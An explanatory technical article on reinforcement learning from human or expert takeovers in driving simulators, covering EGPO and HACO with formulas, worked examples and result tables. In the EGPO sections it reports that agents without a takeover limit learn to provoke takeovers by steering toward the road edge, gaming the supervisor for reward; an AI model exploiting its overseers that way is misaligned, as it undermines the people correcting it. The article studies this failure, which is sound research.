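# Learning from Human Takeovers Without an Environment Reward: EGPO, HACO, TS2C and Proxy Value Propagation

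## Learning from takeovers: the problem and the terms

Learning from takeovers is a way of training an artificial agent, usually one that drives a simulated car, while a supervisor watches and takes control whenever the agent makes a mistake. The supervisor can be a person or a driving program that is already competent. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person sits at a steering wheel in front of a driving simulator while the agent drives. If the car heads for a traffic cone, the person presses a paddle beside the wheel, steers around the cone and hands control back. The agent keeps proposing actions during the takeover, but the car does not carry them out.

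Each time step of such a takeover provides one action for the agent to copy, which the human chose and the car executed, and one to avoid, which the agent proposed and the human overrode. The action to avoid is a less reliable signal because people react late. As Li and colleagues point out, the agent may already be proposing the right correction when the human steps in.

Four methods build on this idea and form one line of research, which Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) trace in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. In EGPO (2021), a trained expert guarded the learner. HACO (2022) replaced the expert with a human and dropped the reward. Two methods followed in 2023. TS2C let an imperfect teacher do the guarding, and proxy value propagation gave fixed values to the human's actions and the learner's overridden actions. All such schemes demand a lot of the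 supervisor, who has to watch, pick the moment to intervene and supply the correction. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, existing systems generally still leave all of this to the operator.

### States, actions and values

The methods use the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Time is divided into steps, ten per simulated second in the main driving experiments of Peng and colleagues. At each step the agent receives a state $s$, a description of its situation. In the MetaDrive simulator (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), the state consists of 240 distance readings to nearby obstacles, the car's speed, heading and steering, and the positions of checkpoints along the route. The agent then takes an action $a$, here a steering value and an acceleration or braking value. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$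 gives the probability of each action in each state.

The environment then returns a reward $r(s,a)$ and the next state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With the usual $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 37% of its weight. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on.

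Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates $Q$ without waiting for the end of the drive. After each step it moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In practice, a neural network computes $Q$, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. A slowly updated copy of the network, called the target network, is used to compute the right-hand side, which keeps the target stable. Repeated updates pass values back to earlier actions on the road. If steering clear of the cone has a value of 1 and there is no other reward in between, the action ten steps earlier that leads there ends up with a value of about 0.90.

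A reward-free method deletes $r$ from this update. The learner never sees the environment's reward, although researchers may still use it to score the finished agent. Without $r$, a $Q$ of zero everywhere satisfies the equation perfectly but provides no information about how to drive. Takeovers provide that information. Training raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action it overrode, and TD learning spreads both values to states where nobody intervened. The result is called a proxy value because it stands in for a value computed from rewards.

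Steering is continuous, so a program cannot find the best action by trying them all. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks, a critic that estimates $Q$ and an actor that learns to output actions with high estimated $Q$. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses a random policy and adds a bonus for randomness, which encourages exploration. TD3 uses a deterministic policy and takes the lower of two critics' estimates, which reduces overestimation of $Q$. Both store past steps in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it, so one step of driving can be used in many updates. PPO, another common algorithm, learns only from the current policy's driving and usually needs more of it.

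Conservative Q-learning (CQL) addresses the case where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot drive at all. The critic will overrate some actions that never occur in the data, the maximum in the TD update will select exactly those, and no experience will ever correct the mistake. CQL adds a term to the TD loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a_{\text{policy}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\,\right]$$

and minimizes the sum. This lowers the values of actions the learner's policy would choose and raises those of recorded actions. A takeover delivers a pair of just this shape, with the overridden action in the first slot and the human action in the second.

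### Why a reward formula or a recording may not be enough

If the reward formula captured what people want from a driver, none of this would be necessary. The standard formula in *MetaDrive* has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{disp}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{speed}} + R_{\text{term}}$$

The first part is the distance covered along the lane since the last step, the second is speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and the third, given at the end, is +10 for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. Over a whole route, the first part adds up to the metres driven, so the penalty for a crash equals the reward for five metres of progress. The car also loses whatever reward it would have collected on the rest of the route. The formula has no term for yielding or for leaving a cyclist some room. One can add such terms, and Li and colleagues concede that more careful reward engineering might work better, but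 somebody has to guess the weight of each new term.

Results in the HACO paper illustrate the problem, though the paper does not present them that way. Under a reward formula similar to this one, a SAC agent scored 387 per episode and the human expert scored 358. Yet the agent reached its destination in only 82% of episodes, compared with 98% for the human, and averaged 0.73 crashes per episode, compared with 0.16. The scores vary so much between runs and episodes that their order could be chance. Even so, a reward that cannot clearly distinguish these two drivers is a poor measure of what people want from a car.

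*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) observes that an agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. A better reward formula does not change this, because the agent still has to make the mistake before it receives the penalty.

Learning from recorded human driving avoids both difficulties. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains a network to predict the human's action from the state. Its weakness is distribution shift. A small error can leave the car slightly too far to the left, in a state the recordings hardly cover because good drivers are rarely there. The network's next prediction is therefore worse, which takes the car further from the recorded states, and the errors compound.

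Li and colleagues recorded an hour of human driving, about 36,000 steps with a 98% success rate, and trained a clone on it. The clone reached its destination in 1% of test episodes, and CQL, trained on the same recordings, reached it in 11%. Drift is probably only part of the explanation, since the test roads were also new to the agents and an hour is not much data.

An older experiment suggests that cloning can work much better. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained an imitation learner on 14 hours of driving and deliberately disturbed the controls during recording to make the learned policy more robust. In traffic, it completed 83% of its trips in the town where they recorded the driving and 38% in a new town. Their reinforcement learning agent completed 7% and 2% after the equivalent of 12 days of driving. Cloning still needs many recordings, including recordings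 of recoveries, and it transfers badly to new places.

### The mixed policy

The obvious remedy for drift is to collect human actions in the states the learner gets into. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, does this by having the learner and an expert share control. In its basic form, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whose action the car executes, while the expert labels every state with the correct action. This suits a software expert better than a human one. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people steer by feeling how the car responds, and that a driver whose commands take effect only some of the time perceives a lag and starts to overcorrect. They instead let the human decide when to take control and then keep it without interruption.

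This arrangement produces the training data in all the later methods. Write $\pi_n$ for the agent's policy ("n" for novice), $\pi_h$ for the human's, and $I(s,a)$ for the decision to intervene, which is 1 if the human rejects action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The mixed policy, in the form that Li and colleagues give for HACO, is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a|s) = \big(1 - I(s,a)\big)\,\pi_n(a|s) + G(s)\,\pi_h(a|s)$$

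$$G(s) = \int I(s,a')\,\pi_n(a'|s)\,da'$$

The first term covers the agent's actions that the human allows. $G(s)$ is the probability that the agent proposes an action the human rejects, in which case the human's own policy chooses the action. If the agent steers towards the cone with probability 0.3, and the human rejects exactly those actions, then $G(s) = 0.3$. For a deterministic agent, $G(s)$ is always 0 or 1. The takeover rate is the share of training steps in which the human is in control.

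The formula is somewhat idealized. It treats the supervisor as judging the proposed action anew at every step, but a real supervisor keeps control for a stretch and, in a driving task, never sees the proposed action. Peng and colleagues displayed the agent's intended action only in a simple grid game, because people had no time to read it while driving. In the driving task, the supervisor judges by where the vehicle seems to be going. Kelly and colleagues' version of the formula is closer to this, since their switch depends only on the state.

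Data from the mixed policy includes the agent's typical mistakes and how to recover from them, which the recordings lacked. However, the agent trains with human protection that it will not have later. It can look competent under the mixed policy because the human rescues it every few seconds, so it should be judged by how it drives alone.

### Simulators and scores

Most of the experiments run in MetaDrive. Its map generator picks a random road block, such as a curve, a roundabout or an intersection, attaches it to an open end of the existing network, and discards the block if the roads would cross. Repeating this can produce an unlimited number of maps. The safety version adds cones and broken-down cars to them. The HACO and proxy value propagation experiments use 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing.

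The separation matters. Li and colleagues found that agents trained on a single map did far worse on new ones, and that the gap closed as the number of training maps grew. This benefit may not carry over to real roads, because a greater variety of generated training maps brought no improvement when they tested agents on scenes rebuilt from Waymo's recordings of real traffic.

CARLA has more realistic graphics and fixed, hand-built towns. The original release had two, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. Later versions added more, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six towns from version 0.9.15. The takeover experiments make little use of the graphics because their agents see a schematic view from above. The HACO agent was trained in Town 1 and tested in Town 2, whereas Peng and colleagues trained and tested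 in Town 1, so the CARLA success rates in the two papers do not measure the same thing.

Three measures recur throughout:

- Success rate is the share of test episodes in which the agent, driving alone, reaches its destination.
- Test safety cost is the average number of crash events per episode, again with the agent driving alone.
- Training safety cost is the total number of crash events over the whole of training, with the supervisor present.

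In MetaDrive's safety scenes, a collision adds to the cost but does not end the episode, so a car can hit a cone and still succeed by arriving. The original CARLA benchmark also logs collisions and lets the car continue, though it imposes a time limit. Under MetaDrive's definition, each time step of contact with a vehicle, an obstacle or the sidewalk adds 1 to the cost, so half a second of scraping along a barrier could count as five "crash events". The later papers often describe the total as a number of crashes, which may overstate how many separate collisions there were.

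### Takeover methods from 2017 to 2020

Researchers used human interventions to train agents before EGPO. Saunders and colleagues had a human watch an agent play Atari games for four and a half hours, replace each catastrophic action with a safe one and give the agent a penalty for it. A classifier trained on these decisions then replaced the human. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent learned from the human's rejections, but it still needed the game's reward to learn how to play. HG-DAgger needs no reward. Kelly and colleagues started with a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions and added up to 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds, both in simulation and on a real car driving among simulated obstacles. They kept only what the human did during takeovers and discarded the agent's driving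 and the actions it had proposed. Intervention weighted regression, which Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, also copies human actions but gives those from takeovers extra weight. Later papers describe this method differently. The HACO paper lists it among methods that ignore the agent's free driving. Peng and colleagues make that criticism only of HG-DAgger, and object instead that intervention weighted regression does nothing to suppress the actions humans reject. They add that it fits each action in isolation, so a rescue at the cone has no effect on the value of the steering that led there.

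## 2021: a trained expert guards the learner (EGPO)

Expert-guided policy optimization (EGPO) combines takeovers with TD learning, so a rescue at the cone also changes the value of the steering that led there. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used a driving program as the supervisor to save a person's time. They call this program the expert. The guardian consists of the expert and a switch that controls when the expert takes over.

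Peng and colleagues trained the expert by reinforcement learning, using PPO with a limit on crashes. Training was long, and each batch contained 160,000 steps of driving. They also doubled the penalty for a crash and added further penalties for dangerous actions, so EGPO still depends on a lot of reward engineering to produce its expert. The trained expert reaches its destination in 86% of test episodes.

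### The switch

At every step the agent proposes an action $a$, and the switch checks how probable that action is under the expert's policy $\mathcal{E}(a|s)$. If the probability is at least a threshold $\eta$, the car carries out the agent's action. Otherwise it carries out an action $a^E$ drawn from the expert's policy, and the step counts as a takeover:

$$(\hat a,\hat c)=\begin{cases}(a,\,0) & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a|s)\ge\eta\\ (a^E,\,1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

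Here $\hat a$ is the executed action and $\hat c$ records whether the expert took over.

Suppose there is a cone ahead, and steering ranges from −1 (hard right) to 1 (hard left). The expert's steering follows a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and $\eta$ is 0.05. If the agent proposes 0.1, the expert's density at that point is about 2.4 and the agent keeps control. If it proposes −0.2, the density is about 0.001 and the expert takes over. Anything between roughly −0.10 and 0.50 would pass. (The paper describes $\mathcal{E}(a|s)$ as a probability between 0 and 1, but for continuous actions it is a density, which can exceed 1.)

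The switch measures disagreement with the expert, which is not quite the same as danger. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.5, the same threshold would allow almost any steering. That makes sense on an empty road, where many actions are fine, but it is less reassuring if the distribution is wide because the expert never met such a situation in training. A narrow distribution triggers takeovers over harmless differences. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, blame narrow distributions for the persistently high takeover rate they measured in EGPO, although Peng and colleagues saw takeovers become less frequent in their own runs.

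The threshold $\eta$ determines how much of the driving the agent does. At $\eta=0$ the expert never intervenes and EGPO reduces to ordinary SAC, while a high $\eta$ leaves nearly all the driving to the expert. Performance fell as Peng and colleagues raised $\eta$ above 0.05, though they do not list the value they used in their main experiments. They also prove an upper bound on the risk during training that depends on $\eta$ and on how often the expert fails.

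Unlike a human supervisor, the switch receives each proposed action directly and evaluates it separately, so a takeover can last a single step and the formula for the mixed policy describes EGPO exactly.

### The value loss

EGPO uses the environment's reward. At each step, its learner, a SAC agent, receives a reward for the distance it covers along the road, and it gets another 20 for arriving. The reward includes no penalty for collisions, so the agent learns about them mainly through takeovers.

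TD learning on its own handles takeovers badly. The car never carries out the overridden action, so no experience can correct the critic if it overrates that action. Fixed datasets pose the same problem, and Peng and colleagues take the remedy from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the paper that introduced CQL. Their critic minimizes

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}^E,\,a\sim\pi_n}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}^E,\,a\sim\mathcal{E}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[(y-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

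The replay buffer $\mathcal{B}$ holds all recorded steps, and $\mathcal{B}^E$ holds only those from takeovers. The last term is the ordinary TD loss, where $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, including SAC's bonus for randomness. The weight $\beta$ is 3.

If the critic assigns a value of 12 to the agent's steering and 10 to the expert's in a state near the cone, the CQL term adds 3 × (12 − 10) = 6 to the loss. Training reduces this term by lowering the value of the agent's steering and raising the value of the expert's. Once the agent steers as the expert does, the two average values are equal and the term has no further effect. The agent's action in this comparison is sampled anew from its current policy, which may have changed since the takeover.

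The TD part uses every step, but the CQL part leaves out those on which the agent drove freely. The actions recorded there are the agent's own, so there is no reason to favour them over others it might take.

### The limit on takeovers

A guarded agent can collect plenty of reward without learning to drive. If it heads for the edge of the road, the expert takes over and drives on, and TD learning credits the reward from that stretch to the steering that caused the takeover. As Li and colleagues later explained, the critic estimates the value of the mixed agent-expert policy instead of the agent's own. Ordinary value learning is enough to produce this behavior, though the EGPO paper describes an agent that "deceives" the guardian.

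EGPO therefore maximizes reward subject to a limit $C$ on takeovers:

$$\max_{\pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c_t\Big]\le C$$

Peng and colleagues set $C$ to 20 takeover steps per episode. An episode can run for up to 1,500 steps.

The usual way to enforce such a limit is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works as a price on each takeover step. A second critic, $Q^C$, learns to predict the discounted number of takeover steps still to come, just as the first critic learns to predict reward. Apart from SAC's bonus for randomness, the actor then looks for actions with a high value of

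$$Q(s,a)-\lambda\,Q^C(s,a)$$

Suppose one action has a value of 50 and leads to ten takeover steps, while another has a value of 45 and leads to two. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.5$ per takeover step, the first action scores higher, 45 to 44. At $\lambda=1$, the second scores higher, 43 to 40. Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so the algorithm has to adjust $\lambda$ during training.

The plain method adds a multiple of the current excess to $\lambda$ after every round of training and never lets $\lambda$ fall below zero:

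$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+K\,(J-C)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the current number of takeover steps per episode. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why this update oscillates. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a running total of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. Suppose $K$ is 0.01 and takeovers fall from 60 to 40 to the limit of 20 over three rounds. Then $\lambda$ grows by 0.4, then by 0.2, and peaks just as takeovers reach the limit. The penalty is now at its strongest, so it pushes takeovers well below 20 and also lowers reward. After that $\lambda$ shrinks each round, and by the time it is low enough for the agent to pursue reward again, takeovers are heading back over the limit.

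Stooke and colleagues also show this mathematically. If $x$ stands for the learner's parameters and $g(x)$ for the excess over the limit, the plain method in continuous time obeys

$$\ddot x+A\,\dot x+\alpha\,g(x)\,\nabla g=0$$

This is the equation of an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The matrix $A$ supplies the damping, and $\alpha$ is the speed at which $\lambda$ adapts. Letting $\lambda$ also respond to the current excess, with strength $b$, changes the damping to $A+b\,\nabla g\nabla g^\top$. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can increase the damping but cannot reduce it.

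A PID controller makes use of this. It sets $\lambda$ from a proportional term (the present excess), an integral term (the running total) and a derivative term (the latest change). With $\delta_k=J_k-C$ for the excess in round $k$, the rule in EGPO amounts to

$$\lambda_k=K_p\,\delta_k+K_i\sum_{j\le k}\delta_j+K_d\,(\delta_k-\delta_{k-1})$$

again with zero as the lowest value. Peng and colleagues use $K_p=5$, $K_i=0.01$ and $K_d=0.1$. If takeovers run at 60, 45 and 30 per episode, the excess in the third round is 10, and the terms contribute 50, 0.75 and −1.5. If the next round brings 18 takeovers, the proportional term drops to −10 and $\lambda$ goes straight to zero. With these settings, the present excess does nearly all the work.

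Stooke and colleagues tried such controllers on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The proportional term damped most of the oscillations, and the derivative term could stop costs from overshooting the limit. Updating $\lambda$ faster without these terms also removed the oscillations, but $\lambda$ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

Put together, EGPO repeats the following steps:

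1. The agent proposes an action, and the switch either lets it through or has the expert replace it.
2. The replay buffer stores the step, including the reward and whether the expert took over.
3. Once the buffer holds 10,000 steps, random batches from it train the reward critic (TD loss plus CQL term) and the takeover critic (TD loss only).
4. The actor moves towards actions with high predicted reward and few predicted takeovers.
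5. The PID controller resets $\lambda$ from the latest takeover count.

### Results on new roads

Peng and colleagues trained each agent for about 200,000 steps on 100 MetaDrive scenes, tested it on 50 others, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They reported the training as 11 hours of driving per agent, but at the ten steps per second used in the later experiments, 200,000 steps would take about five and a half hours.

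| Method | Main source of learning | Success rate | Test safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Reward and crash cost, much longer training | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 1.26 ± 0.57 |
| EGPO | Reward and takeovers | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.35 |
| CQL | 250,000 recorded expert steps | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.30 |
| SAC with crash penalty | Reward and crash cost | 0.68 ± 0.10 | 8.68 ± 3.34 |
| DAgger | Expert's actions in the learner's states | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.67 ± 0.23 |
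| SAC-Lagrangian | Reward and crash cost | 0.65 ± 0.14 | 2.21 ± 1.08 |
| Behavior cloning | 250,000 recorded expert steps | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.17 |

EGPO nearly matches its expert and finishes 20 percentage points ahead of SAC-Lagrangian, which is SAC with a Lagrange multiplier on crashes. Peng and colleagues gave SAC-Lagrangian the same PID controller, so EGPO's lead does not come from steadier control of the multiplier. The comparison still favors EGPO, because it had a trained expert from the first step while SAC-Lagrangian learned entirely by trial and error. The 200,000 steps also exclude the expert's training, in which a single batch was almost as large.

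The fairer comparison is with the methods that learned from the same expert. CQL did best among them with 0.72, so learning from takeovers scored about 13 points higher than learning from recordings, though CQL's results varied considerably between runs. Both CQL and the clone did far better here than with the HACO paper's hour of human driving, but they had seven times as much data. A program's driving may also be more regular than a person's and therefore easier to copy.

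*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) points out that EGPO assumes an expert that already performs well at the agent's task. That paper's own guide does not depend on the task, so it can help with different reward functions. The objection is serious for practical use, because anyone who has such an expert could let it drive. Results also got worse when Peng and colleagues used weaker experts. The EGPO experiment makes more sense as preparation for human supervision, with a program that doesn't tire standing in for the person.

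In testing, the EGPO agent had fewer than half as many crash events per episode as its expert, though both figures vary a lot. The clone had even fewer, but it averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for the EGPO agent. A car that barely moves will rarely crash, so a low test safety cost is weak evidence of good driving unless the success rate is also high.

### Removing one part at a time

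To find out which parts matter, Peng and colleagues changed one at a time and trained the agent again.

| Change to EGPO | Success rate | Test safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.35 |
| No CQL term | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.54 |
| Environment reward set to zero | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.26 |
| No PID controller | 0.67 ± 0.10 | 0.59 ± 0.40 |
| Takeovers by a distance rule | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.60 |
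| No limit on takeovers | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Without the limit, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, so the expert took over nearly all the time during training. In tests without the expert, the agent left the road in every episode. Its return was 38, compared with 388 for the complete method. If the reward is based on metres travelled, as in the standard formula, the agent drove about 40 metres.

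This was the first evidence in this line of research that agents learn to provoke takeovers. Li and colleagues saw the same failure a year later with a human supervisor. The CQL term was still in place but did not prevent the failure. One likely reason is that the term acts only on states where the expert is already in control, while the agent gains by steering towards those states beforehand.

Removing the PID controller lowered performance by 18 points and made training highly unstable. Better tuning might have recovered some of the loss, since Stooke and colleagues found that the size of the oscillations depends on how fast the plain multiplier adapts.

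The distance rule made the expert take over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road boundary. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation. Another possible reason is that a distance rule does nothing when nothing is nearby, while the probability switch also reacts if the agent dawdles or steers oddly on an empty road. The probability switch's takeovers therefore carry information about how the expert drives in general, as well as about imminent crashes.

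Removing the CQL term only lowered the result from 0.85 to 0.80, which could easily be chance with five runs per version and this much variation between them. However, Peng and colleagues report that training became less stable without the term.

The run with the reward set to zero mattered most for later work. The agent still succeeded in 79% of test episodes, a much higher rate than DAgger or behavior cloning and not clearly lower than the complete method. Peng and colleagues describe the occurrence of takeovers as the only supervision left in this run, but the CQL term apparently stayed in place, in which case the agent also learned from the expert's actions.

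This result is not so surprising, because the switch triggers a takeover whenever the agent's action is improbable under the expert's policy, so an agent that avoids takeovers has to drive much like the expert. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that EGPO could serve as an imitation learning method. The environment's reward still influenced the learner indirectly, because Peng and colleagues had used it to train the expert, but the learner did not need to receive it. Li and colleagues cite these ablations as part of the reason HACO dropped both the reward and the probability switch.

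### A first trial with a human

In an appendix, Peng and colleagues report a small trial in which a member of staff replaced the expert. The agent trained on a single map, and the person pressed a paddle to take over whenever they thought it necessary. Each takeover incurred a cost for the agent and added the human's actions to the replay buffer. The trial did not use the threshold $\eta$, since the person decided when to step in.

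After 15,000 steps, or about 25 minutes of driving at ten steps per second, the agent succeeded in 90% of test episodes. The human succeeded in 95% of 20 episodes. SAC-Lagrangian reached 94%, but it needed 185,000 steps and caused about 450 crash events during training, compared with about six under human supervision. An agent trained to imitate 15,000 steps of human driving never reached its destination, even though it had far more human actions to learn from than the EGPO agent.

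The trial is too small to support much beyond the claim that a person can do the expert's job. The reported spread of ±0.30 equals the standard deviation of yes-or-no outcomes when 90% of episodes succeed. It therefore reflects differences between episodes and doesn't show how much results would vary with a second run or a different person. Training on one map also makes the task much easier than the main experiment. Peng and colleagues do not mention removing the environment's reward for the trial, so the human probably replaced the expert but not the reward.

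## 2022: a human replaces the expert and the reward is dropped (HACO)

In human-AI copilot optimization (HACO), one person supervises the entire training run, which takes about 50 minutes, and the agent gets no reward from the environment. The simulator still calculates a reward, but the program that Li and colleagues published hides it from the agent. The supervisor follows a looser rule than EGPO's probability switch, watching the road on a screen and taking over when the car seems to be heading for trouble or isn't making progress.

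An agent without a reward needs something else to maximize. Li and colleagues combine three aims in one objective:

$$\max_{\pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi_n(\cdot|s))-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the proxy value. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is SAC's bonus for randomness, which keeps the agent trying different actions as long as the human allows them. $Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)$ is the expected future takeover cost, and subtracting it favors actions that lead to fewer takeovers.

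Unlike EGPO, HACO sets no limit on takeovers and has no controller to adjust the penalty. It subtracts the takeover value with a fixed weight of 1, so the balance between the aims depends on the size of the proxy values. Li and colleagues call this constrained optimization in their conclusion, but it is strictly a fixed penalty.

### Values without a reward

The proxy values come from a loss that compares the two actions on each takeover step:

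$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_n,a_h)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[I(s,a_n)\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_n$ is the agent's action, $a_h$ is the human's, and $I$ limits the loss to takeover steps. As in EGPO, training lowers the value of the agent's action and raises the value of the human's. It keeps pushing the two values apart even when the human's action already has the higher one. For example, if the agent's action has a value of 0 and the human's has 3, the loss is −3, and widening the gap lowers it further.

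This is the CQL term from EGPO with one change. HACO uses the overridden action recorded in the buffer instead of sampling a new one from the agent. An old mistake therefore keeps losing value after the agent has stopped making it, and this loss doesn't limit the gap between its value and that of the human's action.

To spread the values to other states, HACO uses the TD loss of soft actor-critic with the reward deleted from the target:

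$$\big(y-Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2,\qquad y=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n}\big[\,Q'(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_n(a'|s')\,\big]$$

Here $\hat a$ is the executed action, $Q'$ is the target network, and the term with $\alpha$ is the bonus for randomness. If the agent's likely actions in the next state have an average value of 3 and the bonus is 0.1, then $y$ is 0.99 × 3.1, or about 3.07.

The critic minimizes the sum of the two losses:

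$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2+w\,I(s,a_n)\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big)\Big]$$

Li and colleagues give this formula without the weight $w$, but their list of settings includes a "CQL loss temperature" of 10, which is probably $w$.

The overridden action appears only in the comparison, so its value falls without any check from experience. The human action appears in both losses, and it is easy to work out where they balance. If the critic could set each value independently, it would minimize $(y-Q)^2-wQ$ for the human action, and the minimum is at

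$$Q(s,a_h)=y+\tfrac{w}{2}$$

An ordinary TD learner would reach the same value if every step of human driving earned a reward of $w/2$. Li and colleagues do not describe their method this way, and a real network cannot set each value independently. Still, the calculation shows that a loss with no environment reward can work much like a reward for being where the human drives, which is a problem if the agent can cause takeovers.

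Li and colleagues also checked whether the values spread sensibly. They manually placed a car at many positions on a map, had the trained policy choose an action at each one, and colored the map by the proxy value of that action. Values were low around a vehicle merging into the agent's lane and across a lane full of cones. At an intersection with no clear edge, the values formed a boundary that the agent stayed within. In another scene, the car could pass a vehicle on either side, and values were much higher on the right, which matched the human's preference. Four scenes are limited evidence, but the preference for the right suggests that proxy values also reflect human habits that have little to do with safety.

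### Exploring where the human allows it

The comparison assigns values only in states where the human took over. TD learning can pass those values back to earlier actions only if the buffer contains drives that lead to these states. An agent that settles early on one way of driving may produce very few such drives. Li and colleagues therefore keep SAC's bonus for randomness. If the agent's steering varies a little, the car will sometimes drift left well before the cone and reach a state where the human has driven before. Steering left early then gains some of that state's value.

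The supervisor keeps this exploration reasonably safe, because they should take over when the agent goes too far. But in their 2023 work on proxy value propagation, Peng and colleagues report that people found it exhausting to monitor and correct an agent with noisy actions.

### The takeover cost

The cost of a takeover depends on how different the two actions are:

$$c(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^\top a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

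The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, drawn as arrows with steering on one axis and throttle on the other. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Li and colleagues chose a cosine cost over a simpler constant cost of 1 per takeover because people react late. Suppose the car heads for a cone and the human presses the paddle half a second later. By then the agent is also responding to the cone and proposes (0.5, 0.2) for steering and throttle, while the human executes (0.6, 0.1). A constant cost would penalize the agent's correct action by 1, whereas the cosine cost is about 0.02.

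This does not fully solve the problem, because the cosine cost also leaves the action at fault, five steps earlier, almost unpenalized. With a constant cost, TD learning would pass about 0.95 of the penalty back to that action, but the correction would be penalized too. When the human reacts late, a missing penalty is probably less harmful than a misplaced one, since the agent can still learn from the proxy values to avoid the cone.

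The comparison loss already partly protects against late reactions. If the agent proposes nearly the same action as the human, lowering the value of the agent's action and raising the value of the human's largely cancel out, because the critic hardly distinguishes between the two.

HACO assigns the cost only at the first step of a takeover and sets it to zero for the rest. Li and colleagues reason that the human objected to the action proposed at that moment, so the agent should be discouraged from that action. The human then keeps control until the danger has passed, and the actions the agent proposes in the meantime did not cause the takeover. If every step counted, a three-second takeover, which lasts 30 steps, could incur 30 times the cost of a one-step correction, even though the agent made a single mistake in both cases. The size of the penalty would then depend on how long the supervisor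 tends to keep control.

The drawback is that the agent is penalized only once per takeover, however long it lasts. The comparison of actions, by contrast, applies to every step, so a long takeover does more to raise the value of human driving. This may be one reason agents did worse when supervisors took over rarely and for long stretches.

The cosine also has some odd properties. The action pairs and calculated costs below are illustrations and do not come from the HACO paper. Negative throttle means braking.

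| Agent's (steering, throttle) | Human's (steering, throttle) | Takeover cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | (−0.6, 0.3) | 1.60 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.02 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, −0.3) | 1.91 |
| (0.01, 0) | (−0.01, 0) | 2.00 |

The cost is high, as it should be, when the agent steers the wrong way. But it is close to zero when the agent accelerates three times as hard as the human, because the two action vectors point in nearly the same direction and the cosine does not depend on their length. The cost therefore ignores how hard the agent accelerates unless the human brakes. The last pair shows the opposite error, where two opposing steering corrections too small for a passenger to notice produce the maximum cost while the car is coasting.

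The comparison loss still accounts for the difference in throttle, lowering the value of (0.1, 0.9) and raising that of (0.1, 0.3), but the difference doesn't affect the estimate of future takeovers.

As in EGPO, a second critic makes that estimate, here with the cosine cost in place of the reward:

$$Q^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t)=c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi_n}\big[Q^{\text{int}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

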